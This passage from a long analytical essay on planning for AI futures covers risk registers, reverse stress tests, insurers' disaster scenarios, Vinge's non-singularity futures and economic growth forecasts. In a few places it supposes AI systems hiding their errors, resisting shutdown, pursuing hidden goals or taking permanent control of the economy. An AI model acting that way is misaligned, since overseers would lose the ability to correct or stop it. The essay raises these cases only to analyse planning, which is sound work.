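The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change or antimicrobial resistance, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or people's way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis*, which is separate from the register, covers 26 such risks. AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other events worse, for example by helping attackers automate cyber attacks.

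In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that all risks were under review and that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July edition added seven risks, including interference in democracy and cyber attacks on the water system, but not loss of control of AI. In March, however, a science minister said that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress".

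The chronic category suits a slow loss of jobs or of trust in what people read, but it is a poor fit for a take-off that lasts a few months. Low probability alone doesn't explain the choice of category, because the register's lowest band covers chances below 0.2 per cent. If the chance of a take-off were 1 per cent a year, it would be just under 5 per cent over five years, at the top of the middle band.

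Extinction could also score no higher on the impact scale than Disease X, which already has the top score of 5. In practice, officials wouldn't score extinction, because they remove highly unlikely extremes before scoring. That is reasonable for a hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare, but she can't use the register to find out how much worse than the reasonable worst case a disaster could be.

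### Starting from failure

An ordinary bank stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and estimates the bank's losses. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works back to what could have caused it. British regulators made reverse stress tests compulsory for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

The bank first decides what counts as failure. Under the British rules, this is the point at which its business is no longer viable. That can happen before it runs out of capital, because lenders and customers may lose confidence in it. Its staff then look for events that would bring it to that point and judge how likely they are. If the risk is higher than the bank will accept, its managers have to reduce it.

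Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, of which it could sell $15 billion immediately. The other $85 billion is in long-term loans. Shareholders supplied $8 billion, and the bank owes depositors the other $92 billion. It becomes insolvent if it loses more than $8 billion, about 9 per cent of its loans. It also fails if depositors suddenly want more than $15 billion back, about 16 per cent of their money, even if every borrower is paying on time. Staff who began with a fall in house prices might find only the danger from bad loans.

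Real banks have failed in this second way. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirements in 2007 but depended on short-term borrowing that suddenly became unavailable. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits.

The trustees could also run a reverse test, in which failure means that their worker's $75,500 runs out before she dies. If she lives for thirty years after retiring instead of twenty, the money will run out unless returns are above about 2.6 per cent. The trustees can then ask what might cause long lives and low returns together.

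A reverse test stops at the moment of failure, so a planner doesn't need to know what happens next, and Vinge's horizon is no obstacle. A government could treat human extinction as the failure and work back through the events that would have to come first. Its search would be harder than a bank's, because bankers can study centuries of bank failures, while nobody has seen a machine cause an extinction. The government's list of possible routes to extinction could easily leave out the real one.

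### Insurers' fixed disasters

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market where groups of investors, called syndicates, cover large risks. Since the 1990s its managers have required syndicates to report how much they would lose in a set of "Realistic Disaster Scenarios", such as a hurricane hitting Miami or an earthquake in California.

Lloyd's describes the event and sets the total insured damage. Each syndicate works out from its own policies how much it would have to pay, then subtracts what it could recover from reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. For example, a syndicate might face claims of $400 million and expect to recover $300 million. If it has only $80 million to cover the remaining $100 million, it needs to sell fewer policies on that coast, raise more capital or buy more reinsurance.

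Since every syndicate uses the same hurricane scenario, Lloyd's can compare and combine the results. It might find that ten syndicates rely on one reinsurer that couldn't pay them all. The syndicates also don't have to agree on how likely the hurricane is before they calculate their losses. They have little reason to call it far-fetched, because Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion in Florida and Louisiana in 1992 and drove several of them out of business.

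Insurance moves money from people a disaster missed to people it hit. If a disaster hits everyone, there is nobody to collect the money from, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay either. Similarly, insurers commonly exclude war from ordinary policies because it can produce too many claims at once.

### What makes a disaster usable

Catastrophe scenarios have several advantages that singularity scenarios mostly lack. Planners know roughly how each disaster does its damage, and they can vary the amount of damage to see when a plan fails. Something similar has usually happened before. An institution that can carry out the plan survives the disaster, and a particular body is responsible for preparing the plan.

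| What planners need | Benign singularity | Extinction scenario | Recoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known mechanism | Partly: Good described how machines could improve themselves, but nobody knows what would keep the result benign | Partly: researchers have described routes, such as hidden goals, but nobody has seen one completed | Yes: doctors, engineers and bankers have studied how the damage spreads |
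| Graded severity | Weak: abundance could be larger or more widely shared, but planners have no agreed scale | No: everyone dies | Yes: planners can count deaths, money or years of recovery |
| Precedents | No: growth has accelerated before, but machines have never surpassed people at everything | No: other species have died out, but ours has not | Usually: people have lived through wars, pandemics and bank runs |
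| A surviving institution that can act | Uncertain: people survive, but a pension fund may have no purpose | Only beforehand: no institution survives | Yes: governments, banks or local groups can respond and rebuild |
| A responsible body | No: governments do not usually put anyone in charge of preparing for abundance | Partly: companies and public institutes study the danger, but Britain classes AI only as a chronic risk | Usually: a department, regulator or company has to prepare |

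A planner can work without a direct precedent. Kahn had no nuclear war between great powers to study, so he used the Soviet recovery after the Second World War. But he could not have proposed a civil defence programme if there had been no government to run it, or if he had thought it would make no difference to the outcome.

### Where the line runs

We can test whether AI itself is the difficulty by considering an engineered virus that kills everyone. This scenario does somewhat better on mechanism, because biologists know more about how viruses spread than anyone knows about superintelligent machines, and on responsibility, because every rich country has a health ministry. It does just as badly on the other criteria. Extra hospital beds are useless if everyone is dead, and British officials would presumably exclude the event as a highly unlikely extreme.

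Extinction by war has the same problems. Kahn discussed a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy the world, but his table of postwar states has no row for it. Planners mostly leave out extinction from familiar causes too, so the important division seems to be between disasters people can recover from and those they can't.

Some outcomes are unrecoverable even though people survive. For example, AI systems might take permanent control of the economy and keep everyone fed. A planner who counted only deaths would call that a mild disaster. Under Ayres's measure, the time to recover would be infinite if the planner treated people's control over their own affairs as the loss.

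Asteroids are an exception to this division. Nobody could recover from the largest impacts, but NASA has an office that plans for them. Astronomers have found more than 90 per cent of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide that pass near the Earth's orbit. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Planners can prepare for asteroids because astronomers can calculate their paths, smaller impacts provide precedents of varying severity, and all the useful work is done before impact.

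So planners can use a scenario of unrecoverable disaster if they only want to prevent it. Prevention requires someone who can act in time and knows roughly what to do, even if no institution would survive the disaster itself. Extinction by AI is harder to plan for than an asteroid impact because these requirements are harder to meet. Even a government that accepted the earlier calculations of how much reducing the risk is worth would have to choose among interventions whose effects nobody has measured.

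A large AI accident short of a singularity is much easier for planners to use than a singularity. Suppose many pension funds pay their members through the same AI system, and a faulty update makes it send money to the wrong accounts. The trustees can vary the length of the failure from a day to a month, and the number of funds affected from one to all of them. The global IT outage of July 2024 is a partial precedent, and it led the British government to add "digital resilience failure" to its risk register. The trustees would still exist after the accident, and they could prepare now by giving a second bank a copy of last month's payment file.

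The accident scenario is least clear about who is responsible for acting. The trustees, the AI company, the banks and the regulator might each expect one of the others to step in. This is a familiar problem that they could settle with a contract. The scenario becomes more difficult if the AI system hides its errors or resists attempts to switch it off, because there are fewer precedents and fixes. Even then, the trustees can work out how long they could pay people without the system, so a scenario can involve AI and still be usable.

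### When usable plans fail

Britain had planned for a pandemic for years before Covid-19 arrived. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the worst case for pandemic influenza was that half the population fell ill and up to 750,000 people died. The register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, in which several thousand people might fall ill and up to 100 might die. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

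The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials had concentrated on coping with illness and deaths, and much less on stopping the disease from spreading. They had no system ready to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. The Inquiry also criticised the confusing number of bodies with overlapping responsibilities, and advisers for not challenging one another enough.

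Planners had imagined a far larger disaster than the one that came, but one caused by a different disease. The pandemic scenario had everything in the first column of the table: a mechanism, a scale of severity, precedents in earlier influenza pandemics, and institutions with a duty to prepare. But too many institutions were responsible, which caused some of the same problems as having none. The precedents may also have made matters worse by encouraging officials to assume that the next pandemic would behave like the last ones.

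The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and consider a wider range of scenarios. The government has since partly done so. It now plans for an unknown pathogen and warns that more or fewer people could fall ill than the half it assumes, but its headline figure still comes from the worst case. UKHSA, the British health security agency, also builds a reasonable worst case for each risk in its own assessment, although that assessment covers hazards from respiratory infections to diseases carried by insects.

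In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents", which organisations write to persuade the public, and often themselves, that they control something they do not. Oil companies had a plan for cleaning up a very large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, although nobody had ever cleaned up one that size there. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in the sound in 1989, ships and equipment were slow to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

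Clarke also examined American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war. Planners supported these plans with evidence from hurricanes and floods, in which people had left their homes in fairly good order. The comparison made the plans look tested when they were not, because drivers escaping a hurricane know that the next state is safe and that the roads will still be there the next day.

This objection also applies to Kahn's borrowed precedent. The Soviet Union rebuilt with undamaged factories in the east and an intact government, and a country hit by hundreds of hydrogen bombs might have neither. Planners can't use the table above to tell a sound plan from a fantasy document, since an organisation can supply a mechanism, a scale, a precedent and a responsible department on paper. A better check is whether anyone has tried the difficult part of the plan under realistic conditions. The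 trustees could make one month's payments without their AI system and see what went wrong. A company that claimed it could shut down a superintelligence would find the shutdown much harder to rehearse.

Clarke's argument doesn't imply that all disaster planning is for show. Fire brigades and hospitals practise and use many of their plans. But the argument does mean that making a singularity scenario look more like an ordinary disaster could do harm. Trustees with written procedures for extinction might think they had dealt with it. If they knew they had no plan, they might at least support someone else's efforts to prevent it.

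### Planning for plenty

Benign singularities have no comparable planning tradition, partly because people are rarely blamed for failing to prepare for good news. If a health minister runs out of masks in a pandemic, people die within weeks and a public inquiry follows. Without a plan for sudden abundance, people may get the benefits late or share them badly, but that failure is slower and harder to trace to anyone. Insurers also have no product to sell against large gains, and bank regulators have no reason to test how banks would handle unusually good results.

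Catastrophe planning methods also depend on loss. Kahn compared nuclear wars by their death tolls and recovery times. A reverse stress test needs a point of failure, but pension trustees have not failed if their members no longer need pensions. At most, they could define a failure within a world of abundance, such as members losing their jobs and owning none of the machines.

Governments sometimes plan for windfalls. Norway began saving its oil revenue in a public fund in the 1990s, and its governments aim to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they currently put at 3 per cent a year. At that rate, they could spend $30 billion a year from a $1 trillion fund without expecting it to shrink. They had already seen large gas exports push up the Dutch currency and hurt the Netherlands' other exporters. Much like the disasters that planners can use in scenarios,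 Norway's windfall had a known source, a rough size, a precedent and a finance ministry to manage it.

The early years of a benign singularity might resemble an oil boom closely enough for planners to copy Norway's approach. They could ask who owns the machines, how much of the income to tax, and how quickly to pay it out. The comparison fails if growth continues until money no longer buys anything scarce, because Norway saves on the assumption that future Norwegians will still need the money.

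## Scenarios in which no singularity occurs

A planner who sets singularities aside still has to choose among very different futures. The trustees' pension of $10,000 a year for twenty years costs a different amount in each.

| Future without a singularity | Yearly return | Sum needed today |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 0 per cent | $200,000 |
| Weak growth | 1 per cent | $122,400 |
| Growth at about its past pace | 2 per cent | $75,500 |
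| Long boom | 4 per cent | $29,400 |
| Repeated collapse | Depends on when the collapses come | No sum is safe |

The sum for stagnation is nearly seven times the sum for a boom, and neither future contains a superhuman machine.

### Vinge's four futures of 2005

When Vinge gave his 2005 talk, computing power had been growing exponentially for decades. He based three of his four scenarios on whether that growth would continue, level off or collapse, and he expected a singularity if it continued for long enough.

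In "The Machines Stop", computing collapses. Vinge doubted that bad software alone could cause this, as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about hardware, because nearly everything now depends on semiconductor chips and many of the chips are alike. One threat he named was an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area. He thought people ignored the danger because nobody could put a number on it, while the rewards of computing kept growing. He advised encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation, though not many lives. The trustees could do something similar by keeping a paper list of what they owe to whom.

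In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off, either because engineers run out of ideas for better chips or because programmers cannot manage more complexity. Vinge suggested, half seriously, that the effectiveness of software rises at best with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed improvement, so a second thousandfold increase in power would improve software only as much as the first. The early symptoms would be bloated programs that do little more than the old ones, and enormous projects that fail.

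The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", requires only a few more years of better chips and some spectacular, malignant software. It does not depend on hardware trends continuing beyond that. Vinge thought such a world would be easy enough to understand, unlike a singularity.

He told his audience to watch for symptoms of each future, look for opportunities in it and, if necessary, try to prevent it.

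### The Age of Failed Dreams

Two years later, Vinge devoted a talk to futures without a singularity. He still called a singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome". The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, left out "non-catastrophic" in its summary, an important omission because Vinge also thought many catastrophes were plausible. He argued that if the singularity did not come, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very important.

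Vernor Vinge began with a period he called the Age of Failed Dreams, in which people never work out how to write the software for strong AI. Projects meant to exploit faster hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use well, so manufacturers develop them more slowly, even though no physical limit stops them. Materials research suffers because it relies on new generations of computers. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is.

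The first symptom, failed projects, is easy to find but proves little, because software organisations have had such failures for as long as they have had large projects. The foundation's summary already listed failures at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control, and in 2011 the British government abandoned a national system of patient records after spending billions of pounds. Vinge also expected spectacular failures of total automation. The IT outage of July 2024 showed how much damage one faulty update can do, but people still direct air traffic, so his example of a bug that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point could not yet have happened.

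Another symptom was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. It mostly has, though METR's tests suggest that AI systems can do more and more of it.

The symptoms Vinge expected in this scenario have not appeared. Demand for advanced chips has risen steeply instead of falling. RAND quotes an estimate that AI data centres will need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. Materials scientists use machine learning to search through designs that were once too numerous to check. Vinge also expected very large databases without software to exploit them, but AI companies have trained language models on much of the text on the internet.

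By 2026, the world had not entered the Age of Failed Dreams that Vinge described. AI progress could still stall for other reasons, such as investors losing patience or governments restricting it, and two of the British office's five 2026 scenarios include a slowdown. Planners who want early warning could watch orders for new chips, because in Vinge's account a fall in demand turned software trouble into lasting stagnation.

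### War, a golden age, or a wheel

Vinge saw some comfort in slower progress. He quoted "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially, because people can't keep up with all the new knowledge. A pause might let them catch up. But the threats from war and environmental damage would remain, and he described three futures that could follow.

The first scenario is "A Return to MADness", a pun on mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Environmental stress, which a singularity might have cured, pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation. Nuclear war on one "bad afternoon" sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and they gradually die out. The symptoms to watch for would be worsening shortages and growing arsenals. Vinge was sceptical of the strongest claims about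 nuclear winter, but he pointed out that very clever people kept working to make ever greater destruction possible. A planner who leaves out the singularity to avoid writing about extinction may therefore still have to write about extinction in this scenario.

"The Golden Age" is the hopeful scenario. Population settles at about 3 billion without any disaster, and everyone has a high standard of living. Vinge saw early signs of it in Wikipedia and in how quickly people with hope, information and communication start to behave more wisely than their leaders. He recommended research into longer, healthier lives, arguing that people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take better care of the future.

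Paying a pension for ever would cost the trustees less than they may fear. If their worker retired in forty years and never died, they would need about $231,000 today at a return of 2 per cent, roughly three times the cost of the twenty-year pension. A payment of $10,000 two hundred years from now costs only about $190 today. The trustees would have more difficulty finding an investment that earned 2 per cent for two hundred years.

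Vinge found the "Wheel of Time" scenario much more plausible than the Golden Age. In it, disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation and people rebuild it. The heroes are archaeologists and what he called "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from old code. He admitted that almost nobody knew how large or how long such cycles would be, and Kahn's work on nuclear war was one of the few references he could offer.

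Repeated collapse could cancel ordinary growth. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about seven times larger in a century, so a disaster once a century that destroyed 86 per cent of it would leave no growth in the long run. If the chance of a collapse were 1 per cent a year, the trustees would face about a one-in-three chance of at least one collapse before their worker retired. A larger reserve would not help much if the collapse destroyed it too, so they would do better to spread the reserve over countries unlikely to collapse together.

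Vinge wanted to spread people out in the same way, with self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. These could survive disasters on Earth, and many separate societies could learn from one another's mistakes, much as doctors have learned about heart disease by following thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades. Launching a kilogram into low orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut the cost at least tenfold. Governments could help by promising to buy a fixed amount of launch capacity each year from anyone who met a target price. He conceded that cheap access to space is close to having a weapon of mass destruction, so the policy would add some short-term risk.

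### The Dallas Fed's chart

Most organisations that leave the singularity out of their planning use the incremental-progress scenario, in which technology and growth continue at about their historical pace. This scenario is much less eventful than any of Vinge's futures.

Wynne and Derr (2025), in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, compared futures without a singularity to two with one. Both work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, but the views are their own. Their chart starts with American output per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the arrival of computers. One line continues that trend to 2050. Another, which they consider more reasonable, adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade because of AI. The last two lines show hypothetical singularities,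 one in which machines learn to produce everything and end scarcity, and one in which they wipe people out. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for putting much weight on either.

The extra 0.3 points make people about 3 per cent richer by 2050 than the trend would, because

(1.022/1.019)^10 = 1.03

and the two lines grow at the same rate after the first decade. With output per person of about $86,000 in 2024, the difference in 2050 is about $4,200 a year in today's money.

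Press accounts give slightly different numbers. Thornhill's newspaper column *Who's right about AI* reports growth of 2.1 per cent with AI, although 1.9 plus 0.3 is 2.2. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* gives both the 2.1 per cent and the 0.3 points, and puts the gain at about $2,900 per person, close to the $2,800 that a boost of 0.2 points would produce. The mismatch hardly matters for planning, since nobody can forecast incomes in 2050 to within 1 per cent.

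The choice of 0.3 matters more. Wynne and Derr took it from the bottom of a range published by Goldman Sachs economists. (Moneywise first correctly calls it the floor of the range, but later places it at the optimistic end.) The table shows the effect of other values from that range, and what the trustees would need if their 2 per cent return rose by the same amount for the next ten years.

| Boost to growth for ten years | Income in 2050 compared with trend | Sum the trustees need today |
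|---|---|---|
| None | Same | $75,500 |
| 0.3 points (bottom of the range) | 3 per cent higher | $73,300 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 16 per cent higher | $65,300 |
| 3.0 points (top) | 34 per cent higher | $56,500 |

In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey objects that the two singularity lines rest on no model or regression, and calls them "stories with axes". He thinks a central bank gives such stories undeserved credibility.

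He is right that the lines carry no information about timing or size. The extinction line also has a problem because output per person is output divided by population. It would rise if machines kept producing while people died, and it would be undefined, not zero, once nobody was left. But Wynne and Derr did call the lines hypothetical, and planners can write a scenario without a regression. Shell's planners had no regression for the "three-miracles" scenario, but they did explain what would have to happen first, and a chart has no room for that explanation.

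The chart also leaves out bad futures more ordinary than extinction, which is the only line that falls below the trend. Moneywise reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank would have added a scenario in which AI is "a damp squib", investors' enthusiasm collapses and productivity barely changes. The trustees would be more likely to ruin themselves by assuming 2 per cent and earning 1 per cent than by failing to plan for the end of scarcity.

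### Three scenarios to 2030

A newer set of scenarios, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), is based on a model of how AI could affect the American economy by 2030 if change is modest, substantial or extreme. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells the AI model Claude, and some of the paper's data on how people use AI at work comes from Claude, but the views in the paper are its authors' own.

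The model divides the economy into tasks. Three numbers do most of the work: m is the share of all work that AI can affect, d is how much of that work people actually use it for, and a is the productivity gain where they do, measured as a natural logarithm. Labour earns 60 per cent of income at the start, so the gain in productivity across the whole economy is roughly

0.6 × m × d × a

In the extreme scenario, m is 0.5, d is 0.6 and a is 0.8, which gives about 14 per cent. Output rises by more than that, because higher profits lead companies to invest in more machines.

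| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 per cent | 12 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | More than double |
| Part of it that AI does without a worker | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6 per cent higher | 8.3 per cent higher | 32 per cent higher |
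| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 15.4 per cent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 11.9 per cent |
| Labour's share of income | 59 per cent | 56 per cent | 45 per cent |

All three scenarios start from the same data for mid-2026, when AI was involved in roughly 1.4 per cent of work by the paper's conservative estimate. They differ little until after 2027, so a planner could not tell from today's figures which one she was in. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6 per cent higher than without AI. Opinions varied widely, though. About 30 per cent of people expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time.

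The extreme scenario would strain a pension fund even though its investments might do very well. Income from capital would be 81 per cent higher than without AI. Total income from work would hardly change, but the part earned by managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff would be 31 per cent lower, and nearly 18 per cent of them would be unemployed. Members in those jobs might have to stop contributing just when returns were highest.

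Some of these results depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. The extreme scenario raises the average wage by 9.7 per cent, but could lower it by 9.2 per cent under the same assumptions about AI if companies found it harder to build computers and other capital. If office workers' wages adjusted instantly to lower demand, they would end up 42 per cent lower, with little extra unemployment, but if wages hardly adjusted, almost a quarter of office workers would be unemployed.

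The model cannot produce a singularity, because better research in the model does not make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues choose how fast AI improves, and the model calculates the economic effects. Growth can still reach 15 per cent a year, which would double incomes about every five years. They also leave out catastrophes and rapid progress in robotics, and the robotics omission is largely why they stop at 2030. The extreme scenario is therefore best read as describing how a very capable AI would affect office work over a few years if it did not speed up its own development beyond the assumed rate.

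### Tools and agents

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme futures up to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can make more copies by buying more computers. RAND funded the work from its own income and gifts from several foundations and donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and says donors have no influence over its findings.

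In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology, and α is 0.35. AI helps only by letting researchers raise A a little faster. In Agent World, the formula becomes

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people's work each one does. If there were as many agents as workers and each did one person's work, output would be 57 per cent higher with the same capital and technology. Agents also do research, so A rises faster as well.

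Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying the uncertain numbers. Growth averaged 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. Tool World is therefore an incremental-progress scenario, with a gain close to the one Wynne and Derr expected.

By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of the Tool World economy, though a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, 4.6 per cent for Agent World and 2.0 per cent for Tool World, the ratio would be only about 1.7. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which Sytsma let vary a thousandfold, and on how much of its income society spends on computers.

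Agent World usually wins, which Sytsma acknowledges is unsurprising, since Tool World limits growth to what a slowly growing human population can achieve. He also assumes that someone has made the agents safe and that the economy adjusts to them without trouble. He wanted to estimate what society would give up by sticking to tools. To justify that choice, its benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much people dislike risk.

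That makes Tool World different from Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, where the dreams failed because nobody could write the software. People might have a Tool World because they chose it. A government planner can treat it as an option with benefits and drawbacks, while the trustees have to treat it as something that may or may not happen to them.

### Why growth forecasts differ so widely

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. The title seems to refer to the gap in American output between the highest and lowest forecasts, which adds up to roughly a quadrillion dollars over the ten years. At 30 per cent growth, annual output would rise from about $31 trillion to about $430 trillion in that time.

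The article also reports a 25-fold difference between figures from two economists, Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek (who led the Anthropic Institute's study). Acemoglu's figure is a gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years, while Korinek's is growth of 18 per cent in a single year, taken from one of his earlier scenarios. Because the periods differ, the difference per year is closer to 250-fold.

Economists disagree about which tasks AI can learn. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough, where success depends on context and may take months to judge. He expects AI at best to match average human performance on hard tasks, and to affect only about 5 per cent of output. Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep learning harder ones.

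Forecasters also disagree about how quickly organisations can put AI to use. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, stress that regulation, legal liability and habit slow adoption. For example, a hospital may have software that reads scans better than most radiologists but still have to settle who pays if it misses a tumour. Goldman Sachs expects investors to fund whatever is profitable and rules to be changed to allow it. Electrification took about forty years and computerisation about twenty, but AI might speed up its own adoption by doing some of the paperwork.

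The scenarios differ most depending on whether AI can do research. Earlier inventions made people richer once, and then growth returned to its usual rate because the number of human researchers limited the supply of new ideas. If AI systems can replace researchers, the supply of ideas depends on computers instead, and growth could accelerate as it does in the equations for a singularity.

AI Frontiers proposes an indicator for each of these: wages in different jobs, the use of AI in regulated industries such as health care, and whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May 2026 all three favoured the sceptics, although those who predict explosive growth had not expected it in 2026.

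A planner could not use the wage test alone to tell Acemoglu's future from one with growth of 15 per cent. Under the article's test, a fall in copywriters' pay while electricians' pay holds up would count in Acemoglu's favour. But in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, office wages also fall, and wages for physical work rise by a third. The planner would also need to know how many office jobs were affected.

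Most forecasters expect economic growth to stay near its trend. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports on a survey of economists and other experts whose median forecast for American growth was 2.5 per cent a year, higher than the forecasts of eight out of nine major institutions. Even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected growth of only about 4 per cent. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the economists explain that the gains would spread slowly and unevenly. So someone can expect very capable AI without expecting a singularity, at least if the delays are as long as these economists think.

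### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for long delays. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades. They present this as the median outcome, without giving it a probability. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

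They distinguish three steps: researchers invent new AI methods, companies build products with them, and people and organisations change how they work, which takes time. A breakthrough can speed up the first step without speeding up the others.

Safety concerns cause some of the delay, and hospitals have good reason to be slow. They tried a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

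Developers also have to test and improve products in the real world. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because a car that makes a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Organisations have to change how they work, too. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around production lines.

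Figures on AI use support these scenarios so far. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The Anthropic Institute's estimate for mid-2026, about 1.4 per cent of work, uses a different measure but falls within that range. In March 2026, according to Moneywise, Goldman Sachs had still found no clear link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, despite gains of about 30 per cent in programming and customer service.

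Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb an accident or attack and recover from it. The trustees' plan to give a second bank last month's payment file is a small example, because it works whatever causes the failure and doesn't require them to predict how AI will develop. Narayanan shortens the advice to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. In the essay, he and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, a government that let only two companies build powerful AI might create an expensive duopoly.

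The law professors' review site Jotwell praised the essay but pointed out that this warning does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes, because those laws don't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a more basic objection. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but disputes that gradual effects would make AI continuous with past technologies, since something can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. She also thinks some of their policies may be right, but for the opposite reason. Because AI is not normal, it would be dangerous to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

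That objection is right about the label, but slow effects would still give planners time, which is most of what they want from a normal technology. The essay's weaker claim is that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from putting it to use, so the speed of invention hardly matters. This fits hospitals and factories well, but it fits an AI company less well, because the company can use a new system in its own research before it sells anything. If that research produced a system its makers could not control, slow adoption elsewhere might not protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast take-offs and see no need to plan for one, but slow adoption by customers is not enough to rule one out.

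Building resilience is good advice for Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario and for most risks on Britain's register, but it would not help after an extinction.

### An assumption with good data

The incremental-progress scenario is popular with planners partly because they have a century and a half of data and economic models that fit it. The same institutions exist at the end as at the start, so a finance ministry can ask how its tax system would cope and a pension fund can calculate what it owes. Clients recognise the world the scenario describes. It meets every requirement that the singularity scenarios fail, except that it doesn't challenge what people already believe.

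None of this makes it more likely to happen. The steady 1.9 per cent is an average, and Wynne and Derr describe rapid productivity growth after the Second World War, two sluggish decades from the early 1970s, a boom from the mid-1990s and another slowdown after the financial crisis. The average would have been little help to someone who retired at the end of a slow period. The United States is also an unusual case, a rich country that has had no invasion or revolution since 1870, so its growth figures are weak evidence of how often economies collapse. Starting in 1870 also leaves out thousands of years in which incomes grew far more slowly. The pace of growth has changed before, and a trustee in 1700 who extended the trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

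Planners rarely ask why the growth trend should continue, though they would ask for an explanation if somebody proposed growth of 15 per cent. Part of the reason it might continue is that past growth already includes the effects of electricity, engines and computers. Sustaining the trend may therefore take further inventions as important as those, and AI could be the next one without raising the growth rate.

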